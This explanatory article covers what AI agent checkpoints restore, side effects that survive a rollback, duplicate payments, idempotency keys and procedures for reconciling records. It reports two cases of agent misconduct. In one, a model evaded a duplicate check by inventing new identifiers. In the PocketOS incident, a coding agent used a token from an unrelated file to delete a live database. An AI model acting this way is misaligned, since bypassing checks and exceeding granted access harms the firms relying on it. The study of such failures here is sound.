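# Side effects of AI agent actions that survive a rollback

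## What does an agent's checkpoint save, and what lies outside it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a file editor, a mailbox or a payment service. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, then a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Agents make mistakes, and restarting a long task means repeating a lot of work, so many agent products keep checkpoints, which are saved copies of selected state that the system can return to later. Returning to a checkpoint is called a rollback. Different products label the command "restore", "rewind" or "undo".

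A checkpoint saves only selected parts of the state an agent can affect. The recovery boundary separates the state that a checkpoint restores from everything else. An external effect is a lasting change that an action makes outside this boundary.

### One task, four actions

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to fix a billing problem. At 10:00 the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's conversation and the files in its project folder. The agent then changes a price in one of those files. It commits the change, which saves a version of the project, and pushes the commit to the firm's shared repository on a hosting service. It also emails a customer the new price and pays a supplier $500. At 10:20 an employee notices that the new price is wrong and restores the 10:00 checkpoint.

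The restore brings back the file with the old price in it. The hosting service still has a copy of the commit, which colleagues can download. The commit may also survive on the agent's machine, since coding agents commonly keep their checkpoints separate from the project's version history. The email is still in the customer's mailbox, and the $500 is still gone from the firm's account because the restore doesn't change the bank's ledger.

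The restore therefore changes only the agent's record of the commit, the email and the payment. The conversation now stops at 10:00, before any of them happened. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of agent recovery, uses the term "orphaned effect" for an effect that persists after the record needed to track or revoke it is gone. If the agent resumes with the supplier's bill still on its list, it may pay again, which the study calls "effect replay". *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a $500 transfer that is repeated in this way, leaving the payee with $1,000.

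### Three kinds of recovery boundary

The example assumed a checkpoint of both conversation and files, but real products differ a good deal in what they save. Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems, five of them closely, and sorted all twelve by the main thing a rollback restores. Some mainly restore the state of the agent framework, the software that runs the model and passes its tool calls along. Others restore the files in a workspace, and a few restore a whole sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent works.

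| Boundary | System | What it saves | When it saves | How it restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, steps still to run | After every batch of steps | Resumes from the latest or an earlier checkpoint and runs all later steps again |
| Framework state | CrewAI | Task progress and outputs, agents' memory | By default, when a task ends | Resumes from a chosen checkpoint and skips tasks already marked complete |
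| Workspace files | Hermes | Project files | Before a file write or a destructive terminal command | Puts files back and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
| Workspace files | Cline | Project files, each copy tied to a point in the task history | After a file change or a terminal command | Puts back the files, the task history or both, as the user chooses |
| Whole sandbox | E2B | Disk contents, memory and running processes | When the developer's code asks for it | Starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

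LangGraph treats a task as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as model or tool calls. It runs all the nodes that are due in one batch, called a "superstep", and then saves a checkpoint, which does not include files. If the firm's agent had relied on LangGraph's checkpoints alone, going back to one from before the edit would have restored the earlier conversation but left the wrong price in the file. CrewAI's checkpoints also leave out files. CrewAI avoids repeating finished tasks, but by default it saves only when a task ends, so if a task makes a payment and then crashes, no checkpoint records the payment.

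Hermes and Cline do cover files. Both keep copies in a shadow Git repository, a second version history that leaves the project's own unchanged. However, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the Hermes manual page on the feature, checkpoints are off until the user turns them on. By default, they leave out any file over 10 MB. They also leave out Git repositories nested inside the project, and Hermes takes no checkpoints when its terminal runs in a container. An ordinary restore skips every file that the user has edited since the agent last wrote to it, which protects the user's work but makes the rollback partial.

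Checkpoints in the developer kit for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cover less. Rewinding restores files that the agent changed through three particular editing tools. If the agent changed a file only by running a terminal command, the change stays. The conversation also stays, so the agent continues from a transcript that includes edits no longer on the disk. Cline users can deliberately create the same mismatch by restoring the files without the task history, or the opposite one by restoring the history without the files.

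Saving the whole sandbox is worthwhile because files and running programs depend on each other. A program in the middle of its work has files open and half-finished results in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a fast method for saving sandboxes, points out that rolling back only the disk or only the memory leaves the two inconsistent. Its examples are two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, which reset the project's files with Git but lose the running process. E2B avoids this by briefly pausing the sandbox and copying disk and memory at the same instant, then letting the original continue. Developers can start several new sandboxes from one snapshot, and in the firm's case each of them would hold a supplier's bill that looks unpaid.

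Even the widest of these boundaries leaves some state out. The snapshot doesn't include the agent's conversation if a framework stores it on another machine, and it doesn't include anything stored on the computers of the bank, the mail provider or the code host.

A checkpoint can save the state of the world along with the agent's only in a resettable task environment, which is where researchers often test rollback. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each checkpoint pairs the agent's history with the state of the task environment, and a rollback restores both. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on benchmarks of long tasks. This is decent evidence that going back and trying again helps an agent, but it has little bearing on mailboxes and banks, which have no reset.

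### What a restored system consists of

Wu and colleagues put all this into a small model. Write *c* for the time of the checkpoint and *r* for the later time of the rollback. Let *S* be the internal state that the checkpoint covers, *U* the internal state that it misses, and *W* the outside world. Just before the rollback the whole configuration is (*S*(r), *U*(r), *W*(r)). Just after it, the configuration is

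(*S*(c), *U*′, *W*(r)).

A rollback returns the saved part to time *c* and leaves the outside world as it is now. The part in between gets a prime mark because its condition varies. A program that the checkpoint missed may still be running in its present state, it may have restarted from an older state, or another component may have rebuilt it.

In the firm's case, *S*(c) contains an unpaid bill, but the money has already left the bank account in *W*(r). An uninterrupted run would never have reached this combination, yet the checkpoint is intact and the restore worked correctly. A wider boundary shrinks *U*′, and a perfect one removes it, but *W*(r) remains in the formula however good the checkpoint is.

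Such a mixture is harmless as long as nothing in *S*(c) depends on the part of *W* that has changed. If the rolled-back task has nothing to do with suppliers, the missing record of a payment may never matter to the agent, though it will matter to the bookkeeper. But somebody has to know which parts of *S*(c) depend on which parts of *W*. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, sets a related requirement: external commitments are not memories, but they must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised them. A rollback can break that link by erasing the internal state. How often this leads to failures in practice is a separate, empirical question.

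### The output commit problem

Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot erase a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money a customer has taken. The survey models the outside world as a participant in the system that exchanges messages with the rest but never rolls back.

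A customer asks a cash machine for $100. The bank's computer records the withdrawal in its working memory, the machine pays out, and then the computer crashes and returns to a checkpoint from a minute earlier. The customer has the cash, but the account still shows the full balance. To prevent this, the computer must write the withdrawal to storage that survives a crash before the machine pays out. In general, a system that may roll back must not release any output until the state that produced it is guaranteed to be recoverable. This is the output commit problem, for which Elnozahy and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini.

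The survey measures the resulting delay in two ways, by how long a message waits between being issued and going out, and by how much the extra work slows the system down. The wait can be long when many processes save their checkpoints together, since all of them have to finish before one message may leave. The patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes a way to reduce the delay. Processes keep working without waiting for storage, and the system tracks which messages led to which. A message may leave once stable storage holds a log of every message that contributed to it.

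*Remus* (Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues) describes a system that protects an ordinary server against hardware failure by copying its state to a backup machine as often as every 25 milliseconds. Incoming network traffic reaches the server at once, but outgoing traffic waits in a buffer until the backup confirms that it has the matching checkpoint. Seen from outside, the server runs "tens of milliseconds in the past", a delay most users would never notice.

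Agents are harder to treat this way, but *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tool calls. Its software holds emails and money transfers at a gate and gives the agent a receipt marked only "queued". It releases each action once the surrounding work is complete and no conflicting earlier work can still arrive. If the work fails, the email is never sent. In a test, the gate stopped all 500 sends that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. The paper states that this result depends on three conditions. Every tool call with an effect must pass through the gate. Someone must have correctly described each kind of action, including what it touches and whether it can be undone. The program that coordinates the work must not report earlier work as finished before it is.

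Atomix delays actions much longer than Remus does. Remus holds a network packet until some memory has been copied, while Atomix holds an email until a whole phase of the agent's work is finished, so the agent cannot use the reply during that phase. Some steps cannot wait because the agent needs their result to continue. For example, an agent planning a trip needs the hotel's real confirmation before it can plan the rest. Atomix therefore makes reservations immediately and cancels them if the trip falls through, possibly for a fee. Outsiders can see those reservations in the meantime.

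The classical rule protects against crashes by ensuring that the system can recover the state from which it sent its output. But no gate helps an employee who decides at 10:20 that the agent's work since 10:00 was a mistake. By then the agent has sent the email and the system has stored its record, as the rule requires, but returning to 10:00 discards that record. Most agent products lack even this crash protection. Wu and colleagues found that none of the systems they reviewed had a general mechanism for tying arbitrary external effects to the agent's checkpoints.

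### Effects with an inverse, effects with a remedy, and the rest

Several groups of researchers have classified actions in nearly the same way, by what can be done about them once they have taken effect outside the boundary. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the most formal version. It sets aside actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and divides the others by the means available to undo them.

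- **Exact inverse.** Some second action returns the world to precisely its earlier condition. Creating a file and then deleting it is their example.
- **Compensation only.** No inverse exists, but a further action leaves the world in an acceptable condition. One can cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
- **Neither.** No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. They name the deletion of unique data without a backup.

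From this they conclude that no improvement in the planner or the model can spare an agent the work of undoing the second kind, or make the third kind reversible. The result follows directly from the definitions, but its practical point is sound. Reducing that work requires changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function, or postponing the irreversible steps.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for an exact inverse of an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must already have the power to write that state back without asking anyone. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

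The firm's price file can be restored safely until a colleague edits it. After that, putting back the old copy also erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files, and restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions kept the colleague's change when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file for a person to sort out when both edits fell on the same line. They found a similar problem in databases. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent touched it, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added.

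The commit shows that one action can fall into more than one category. The firm can push another commit that restores the old price, which is a compensation because the faulty version remains in the history. But it cannot change the copies that others have already downloaded.

The $500 payment is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about it. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction among the irreversible actions, as does *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs. Mohammadi and colleagues count refundable purchases as reversible at a cost and bank transfers as irreversible. The difference lies mostly in the terms of the payment. If the supplier agrees to refund the money, the firm has a compensation, but the bank's ledger still shows two transactions instead of none.

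The disagreement looks sharper over email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* classes a mistaken notification the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues class email as irreversible. So do Waghmare and Sufi, who put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Both sides have a point. If an email gives a customer the wrong price, a correction can fix the customer's false belief, but nothing can make the customer unlearn what the email contained.

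Once a person has read a message, exact restoration is impossible, and no technical improvement will change that. A backup holds only the sender's earlier state, and nobody can return the reader's memory to an earlier state. Deleting the message removes a copy from the mailbox, but the reader still remembers what it said. If a firm emails a customer the wrong price and then sends a correction, the customer knows both the wrong price and that the firm made a mistake. The customer may also have acted already, by placing an order or forwarding the email, and the same problem applies to each further reader. Waghmare and Sufi rule out exact restoration as soon as an outsider receives the message, without requiring proof that it was read. That is cautious but sensible, because a sender can seldom be certain that a delivered message is still unread.

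Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of these, 333 change nothing. Among the other 203, they judged 31 exactly restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. Tools were typically labelled hard to recover because a human or an outside process would have to step in. The figures are rough, because the labels are drafts produced with AI help and reflect the broadest thing each tool can do rather than its everyday use. One of the two researchers later reviewed a sample of 150 tools, again with AI help, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the other 148 ratings matched the drafts. Most of the mismatched ratings were more severe than the drafts, so the review gives no reason to think the drafts overstate the severity.

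The harm an action does depends on more than whether it can be undone. An email that names the wrong meeting room cannot be unsent but does almost no damage. A wrongly cancelled delivery of medicine may be easy to reorder and still arrive too late.

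## What goes wrong when an agent resumes after its actions have taken effect?

If the firm's agent resumes after the 10:20 restore, it may pay the supplier again. That second payment would be new damage caused by the rollback, on top of the first payment, which the rollback didn't undo. This kind of effect replay can happen with any action that adds something each time it runs, such as sending an email, placing an order or renting a server.

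An orphaned effect can do harm even if nothing runs twice. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that requests a new cloud credential and crashes before recording its identifier. After the rollback, the agent requests another credential and manages the new one. The first still works, but no one is tracking it, so no one will think to revoke it.

### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

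Ordinary programs have always had to deal with duplicate requests, because networks lose messages. If a program sends a payment request and gets no answer, the request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The program can't distinguish the two cases, so it risks paying twice if it tries again and not paying at all if it gives up.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program sends with its request. The payment service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without moving any money. According to Stripe's documentation page *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API also compares the two requests and returns an error if details such as the amount differ. A program that repeats a $500 payment with the old key therefore gets the old confirmation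 back, but if it sends a new key, it pays again.

The protection also expires, because Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old and treats a deleted key as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells programmers to retry with the same key and details during the first 24 hours, then to stop and find out what happened. An employee who restores a three-day-old checkpoint is well outside that period.

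### Why a restored agent sends a new key

In the $500 transfer that Zheng and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent to send the money to Bob, and the system saves a checkpoint. The agent makes up a random reference, which serves as the key, and sends the transfer. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that reference, so it pays Bob and stores the reference. A later step then crashes the agent, and the framework restores the checkpoint. The checkpoint was saved before the reference existed, so the agent makes up a new one and sends the transfer again. The bank finds no match and pays Bob a second $500. The bank's duplicate check worked as designed both times, and its records contain two ordinary transfers with different references, while the agent's record contains only one.

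Zheng and colleagues tested this using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten runs without one did. Ten runs is a small sample, but if the true rate were 70%, all ten would produce a duplicate only about 3% of the time. The setup is a bigger limitation than the sample size, because they used one model, one agent product and a bank they had built themselves, and they placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action. The result is good evidence that the failure is easy to produce, but very little evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

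They attribute the failure to the variability of language models. A model asked the same thing twice may write two slightly different requests. This can happen even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make its output repeatable, because of rounding in the hardware. But variability is only part of the explanation. A random key is supposed to differ every time, so an ordinary program that generated a new one after a restore would also pay twice. Ordinary programs avoid this by storing the key where the restore doesn't reach, or by computing it from something fixed, such as an invoice number. The agent in the example did neither, and the rollback erased its only copy of the key.

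Agents that remember their first attempt do much better. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 test episodes in which requests to simulated services failed in various ways. When an action went through but its confirmation was lost, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. Li had told them to do everything exactly once, and they usually checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. A restored agent doesn't remember sending a request, so it has no reason to check. Li also tested retries made while the original request was still in progress, when checking doesn't help. None of the 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate, while both retries with a new key did.

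A model may fail to reuse a key even when it can see it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a request that had timed out, along with its key. Two of them, Sol and Terra, reused the key in 40 of 40 decisions under every wording. The weaker Luna also reused it in 40 of 40 when the prompt showed no other key, but only 10 times when the prompt added an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key".

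A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse still in a pilot with 17 episodes reported in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). The model was told to attach an identifier to each change it made. Harm occurred in six episodes without this rule, in five with it, and in seven when the software also rejected every change that lacked an identifier. The model kept giving new identifiers to old operations. Three times, the software flagged a repeat of finished work, and each time the model got round the check by choosing a new identifier. The pilot is too small to show whether the rule helps a little, but the rule clearly didn't solve the problem. Trofimov and Novikov also cite a study of crashes, *When to Cross the Rubicon*, in which agents made up new identifiers in 29 of 66 recoveries.

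Developers could compute the key from the content of the request instead of letting the model choose it. Trofimov and Novikov checked this against 30 recorded recoveries that had done harm. Content-based keys would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of them, depending on which details went into the key. But they would also have matched at least 250 changes that the tasks required. For example, an agent may put a product in a shopping cart, empty the cart and then need to add the product again. Payments have the same problem, since a firm may owe a supplier two instalments of $500.

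Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only if the receiving service supports them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) suppressed confirmations while two small Llama models worked through twelve business tasks. Simple retries duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because only three of the tasks used a service that recognised them. With keys, those three tasks had no duplicates. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a similar gap in a checkout protocol with two interfaces. One requires a key for every purchase, but the other, which agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, accepts purchases without one. In the formal model, repeating a request without a key could repeat both the payment and the order.

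### Approvals that work twice

Rollback can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use code and uses it. Someone then restores a checkpoint from just after the approval. The code is back in the agent's conversation and appears unused. The service that receives it will refuse it if it keeps a list of used codes, but if it only checks whether the code is genuine, it will accept it again, possibly for a different customer's data.

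Zheng and colleagues tested services with and without a list of used codes, again in simulation. The service without a list accepted the spent code in both of two trials, and the service with one refused it every time. Two trials are too few to estimate a rate, but the first result should hardly vary, because the code is still genuine after it is used and a service that keeps no record of use can't distinguish the second use from the first.

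The list also has to survive the restore. Zheng and colleagues point to a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and other secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore of Vault's own database. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes keeping one lasting record for each approval, which a new session cannot duplicate.

Approvals can also go wrong inside the agent framework. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five frameworks resume interrupted work. In one LangGraph test, Khan answered yes to a request for a person's decision, then went back to the point where the program was waiting for that decision and answered no. In all five releases tried, LangGraph stored the new answer but returned the result of the old one. An employee who went back to withdraw an approval would therefore get the approved outcome again. Khan also had several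 processes resume from the same waiting approval at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, so a single approval produced several effects.

There is little other research on this. Ding and colleagues count the return of used-up authority among the most serious recovery failures, but only 27 of the 435 works they coded offer any rollback. They found none that tests rolling back outside effects after the permission for them has lapsed.

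### Frameworks that repeat finished steps

Zheng and colleagues searched the public discussions and documentation of 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover effects for every one. CrewAI users reported emails that were sent twice, and users of n8n, a tool for automating workflows, reported repeated charges. According to Google's documentation for its agent kit, rewinding doesn't undo external effects. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

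These reports show that the problem is widespread, but not how often it occurs, because a popular framework gets more complaints simply by having more users. Several of the reports are also unrelated to rollback. In one, a voice agent called its tools twice because it had started preparing its answer early.

Khan's more controlled tests use fixed versions of each framework and no language model, so model variability can't explain any of the repeats. According to LangGraph's documentation, steps that finished successfully don't run again after a failure. But in version 1.2.9 they ran again after a crash, even when LangGraph had already saved their results. They did not run again after an ordinary pause for human input. CrewAI's documentation describes similar behavior for its checkpoints, but in version 1.15.2 completed methods ran again. A third framework, pydantic-graph, could not resume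 at all after a crash in the middle of a step, which prevents duplicates but leaves the work unfinished.

A developer who relies on the documentation may therefore leave out a safeguard the program needs. Frameworks change quickly, so the versions matter. Khan found that two other LangGraph faults, known from earlier releases, were gone in 1.2.9.

### How often restored agents go wrong

In the largest measurement, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks in each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), for a total of 1,735 runs. For each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own restore feature, repeated the work that followed, and looked for five types of failure. E2B, the only one of these systems that saves a whole sandbox, has its own column here.

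| Failure | What goes wrong | All 1,735 runs | E2B's 347 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs, such as the file whose approval it remembers | 1,166 (67.2%) | 0 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | Saved parts come from different moments, such as a passed test and the code from before the fix | 489 (28.2%) | 0 |
| Outside mismatch | The restored plan relies on facts that have changed, such as a list of current employees | 198 (11.4%) | 55 |
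| Diverging replay | A repeated step gives a different result, such as a random check that now misses a defect | 1,174 (67.7%) | 175 |
| Unrecorded external effect | An action has taken effect but the agent's record of it is gone | 40 (2.3%) | 1 |

Wu and colleagues counted a difference if it could change the outcome of the task, so the high figures in the table are for runs with a hazard that may not have caused any damage. They also showed, in demonstrations on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph, that an attacker who can influence an agent's instructions or tools can deliberately provoke such failures.

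The rate of unrecorded external effects is low, at 2.3%, mostly because of the choice of tasks. The benchmarks involve files, local databases, system settings and a simulated household, and tasks such as tidying a folder or finding a mug have no external effects to record. According to a manual check, the detection method also missed about a tenth of the unrecorded effects, but that changes the figure very little. The study doesn't report how often a restore goes wrong after an agent has paid someone or sent something, which would be a more useful figure.

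Trofimov and Novikov come closer to that number, although they studied retries after errors, not rollbacks. Their agents wrote short programs that made several changes to simulated apps, such as filling a cart and placing an order. Sometimes a program failed halfway, with the first changes already in place. The agent saw the error, rewrote the program and continued. Nobody had planted these failures, which makes them more realistic than most of the evidence. Of 143 such cases, 30 ended in harm. Weighted to represent the full set of recorded runs, the rate is about one in four, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%.

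Two thirds of those 30 cases were duplicates. In the rest, the agent deleted data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product no one had asked for or emptying a cart a user had filled before the task began. A key doesn't prevent a wrong order that the agent places for the first time. All 30 violations were still there at the end of the run. Nearly all the cases come from a shopping app, and few involve recent models, so the rate may well be lower today. But it could be higher for a restored agent, which can't see what it had just done, as these agents could.

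### Saving before or after the action

Changing the order of acting and saving doesn't reliably fix this. The system could save the checkpoint right after making a payment, or record the payment first and then make it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows, each with one lasting outside action. The actions were 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources. They forced a failure between the action and the save, then let the system recover from its latest checkpoint. Acting before saving went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, and saving before acting went wrong in 93.

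Neither paying first nor saving first can work, because the payment and the record of it are in two different systems and no single operation changes both. If the agent pays first and crashes before saving, the checkpoint still lists the bill as unpaid, so the agent pays again. If it saves first and crashes before paying, the checkpoint lists the bill as paid, so the agent skips the payment and the supplier gets nothing. Shortening the gap between the two steps makes a crash inside it less likely but can't rule one out. The 90 and 93 show how badly recovery works after such a crash, not how often one happens in practice, since the researchers caused the failure every time.

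A more detailed log doesn't solve this problem either, because it can't contain a result that never reached it. In a test of *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, the crash came just after an outside service had completed the third of six steps and before the agent could record it. All 24 runs eventually produced the correct final output, but the outside service had recorded 174 effects instead of the expected 144, six for each run.

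The two orders leave opposite mistakes in the agent's record. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how each affects task completion in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents right after a database change, then independently varied whether the change was present in the database and whether the agent's record reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over from that point. When the change was present, the models completed 49% of tasks with a true record and 38% with a false report of failure. When it was absent, they completed 45% with a true record and 28% with a false report of success.

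A false report of success therefore lowered task success more, by 17 points against 11. This makes some sense, because an agent that believes a step is done has little reason to return to it. The comparison with rollback isn't exact, since a restored agent usually has no report of the action, which may mislead it less than a false one. Task success is also different from harm. Most firms would probably prefer a missed transfer to a double one, for example, because they can still send the missing money.

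Neither order helps the employee who restores the 10:00 checkpoint, because restoring it discards any later record of the payment. Protection has to come from something the rollback doesn't change, such as the bank's own check for duplicate payments or a separate log of outside actions.

### Would a fuller snapshot help?

A fuller snapshot solves part of the problem. Wu and colleagues found no incomplete coverage or inconsistent checkpoints in E2B's 347 runs, while the systems that save only framework state or only files had hundreds of these failures. This is an advantage for an agent that works entirely inside its sandbox.

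The other three types of failure remained. In 55 of the E2B runs, the restored agent relied on outside facts that had since changed, and in 175 it got a different result when it repeated a step. Only one run had an unrecorded external effect, but E2B had few chances to produce one in these tasks, so this isn't evidence that snapshots prevent them. Even a perfect snapshot from 10:00 will show a bill as unpaid if the agent paid it later.

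A wider restore can make effect replay more likely, because it erases more of the evidence. If the agent saved the bank's receipt in its sandbox, and its conversation is stored there too, restoring the whole sandbox removes both. A restore that only puts files back, like the one in Claude Code's developer kit, leaves the conversation as it was, so the agent can still read there that it has paid.

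## How can restored records be reconciled with what already happened?

Reconciliation means comparing restored records with those of outside systems and settling the differences, as bookkeepers do when they check a firm's accounts against its bank statement. After a rollback, this has to happen before the agent resumes.

Suppose an agent buys office supplies for a firm. The system saves a checkpoint at 14:00, and the agent then spends half an hour sending orders to a supplier's online ordering service. At 14:30 an employee notices an order for 50 desks instead of 5 and restores the checkpoint. The agent's shopping list now shows nothing as ordered. Reconciling its records with the orders already sent takes five steps.

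1. Stop everything that could still act. Besides the agent, this includes queued messages, scheduled jobs and automatic retries, which could change the outside world while someone is checking it.
2. List every action since the checkpoint. The list has to come from a log that the rollback didn't touch, for instance one on the gateway that passes the agent's requests to outside services.
3. Ask each outside system what it recorded over the same period. The log contains what the agent sent, but only the supplier knows what it accepted.
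4. Classify each action as done, not done or unknown.
5. Settle each action. If it is done and the firm still wants it, enter it in the restored records. If it is done but wrong, compensate for it. If it isn't done, the agent can try again. If it is unknown, look for more evidence, and escalate to a person if none turns up.

| Order | Log outside the rollback | Supplier's records | Class | What to do |
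|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chairs | Sent, confirmed | 20 chairs on order | Done | Enter the order and its number in the restored records |
| 50 desks | Sent, confirmed | 50 desks on order | Done, but wrong | Cancel, check that the cancellation worked, then order 5 |
| 10 lamps | Sent, refused as out of stock | No order | Not done | Order later or elsewhere |
| 8 monitors | Sent, no answer before the time limit | No order so far | Unknown | Don't reorder yet; gather evidence or escalate |
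| 1 carpet | No entry | 1 carpet on order | Done, but by whom? | Find out who ordered it before changing anything |

The order for 20 chairs is the easiest case to get wrong. The order is correct, so nobody has a reason to look at it, but the agent will order another 20 unless someone enters it in the restored records. The table includes the carpet because a comparison that starts only from the log would miss it. The log may have a gap, or a colleague may have ordered the carpet by phone. If a colleague ordered it, cancelling the order would undo their work.

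The log should also contain the idempotency key of every request, since the restore may have erased the agent's own copy. And the agent has to see the outcome of the reconciliation, because the models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks when their record of an earlier action was false.

### When a request gets no answer

The monitors are harder to reconcile because the order request got no answer, so the firm can't tell whether it went through. The supplier's order list is empty, but the request could still be on its way, or the list could be out of date. If the firm assumes the order failed and orders again, it may end up with 16 monitors.

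Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that what the firm can safely do depends on what the supplier guarantees. If the supplier recognises idempotency keys and the key is still valid, the firm can resend the order with the old key. If the supplier guarantees that any request it has received takes effect within, say, ten minutes, and that its list is then accurate, an empty list after ten minutes means the order won't take effect. If the supplier guarantees neither, the firm may have no safe automatic step, in which case a person has to take over. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving that person the original requests, the known effects, the open possibilities, the remaining work and the actions still permitted.

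They built software that follows this reasoning. It keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far and blocks any action that would do new damage in even one of them, however unlikely. It marks a task complete only if the task is complete in every situation still on the list.

In a simulation with 20 business scenarios and 37 hidden situations, stopping at once left 2 tasks provably complete, and both had been complete from the start. Four more active strategies reached 28 each. Three of them used simple rules or looked one step ahead, and the fourth searched through possible sequences of actions and answers. Compared with one set of simple rules, the search saved 4 of 192 units of simulated fees but took about 9.5 seconds of computation instead of 0.14. This is good news for a firm writing its own recovery procedure, because a short list of rules (ask, wait, resend with a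 valid key, otherwise hand over) provably completed as many tasks as the search.

Some cases remained unresolved under every strategy. In one, the action had succeeded, but no evidence available to the software could show it. Even with a careful procedure, a person will sometimes have to investigate an order that went through, because the software could only guess whether it had.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the job to two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Given only the evidence, the models completed 9 of 58 cases. When the software also recommended a next action, they completed 30. With recommendations, the number of unsafe actions they proposed fell from 317 to 123, and the number of times they falsely declared a task complete fell from 218 to 76. A separate check blocked all of these proposals, so the result is stronger evidence for having such a check than for trusting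 either model to reconcile records alone.

The test was easier than real use because the software had a full list of how each simulated service might behave, including on later attempts. No real firm has such a list for its suppliers. The scenarios also came from families that the researchers had used during development. They didn't test recommendations from the simple rules, so the improvement from 9 to 30 isn't evidence for the search in particular.

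### Rebuilding bookings at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had to reconcile three months of records by hand after a coding agent deleted its live database. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to April 24, 2026. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

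The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway did mention in its documentation, in a list of caveats, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

After the restore, the company was in the same position as a rolled-back agent, with records that stopped three months earlier and showed nothing that had happened since. On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar integrations and email confirmations. These sources were usable because they were stored where neither the deletion nor the restore could affect them, as a gateway log would be.

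The restored database was also missing the accounts of businesses that had signed up in the previous three months, but those businesses still existed in Stripe, which kept billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

It may have taken less, because Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced this on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), which describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway confirmed the recovery in a statement quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's post explaining the recovery mentions separate "disaster backups" that it keeps for events such as hardware failures. A further reconciliation was probably needed to merge the recovered data with the new entries that the rental businesses had made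 in the old copy in the meantime.

PocketOS could not have relied on this. Earlier that month, in a help forum thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer had asked Railway to restore a lost volume. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the recovery period to both kinds of deletion.

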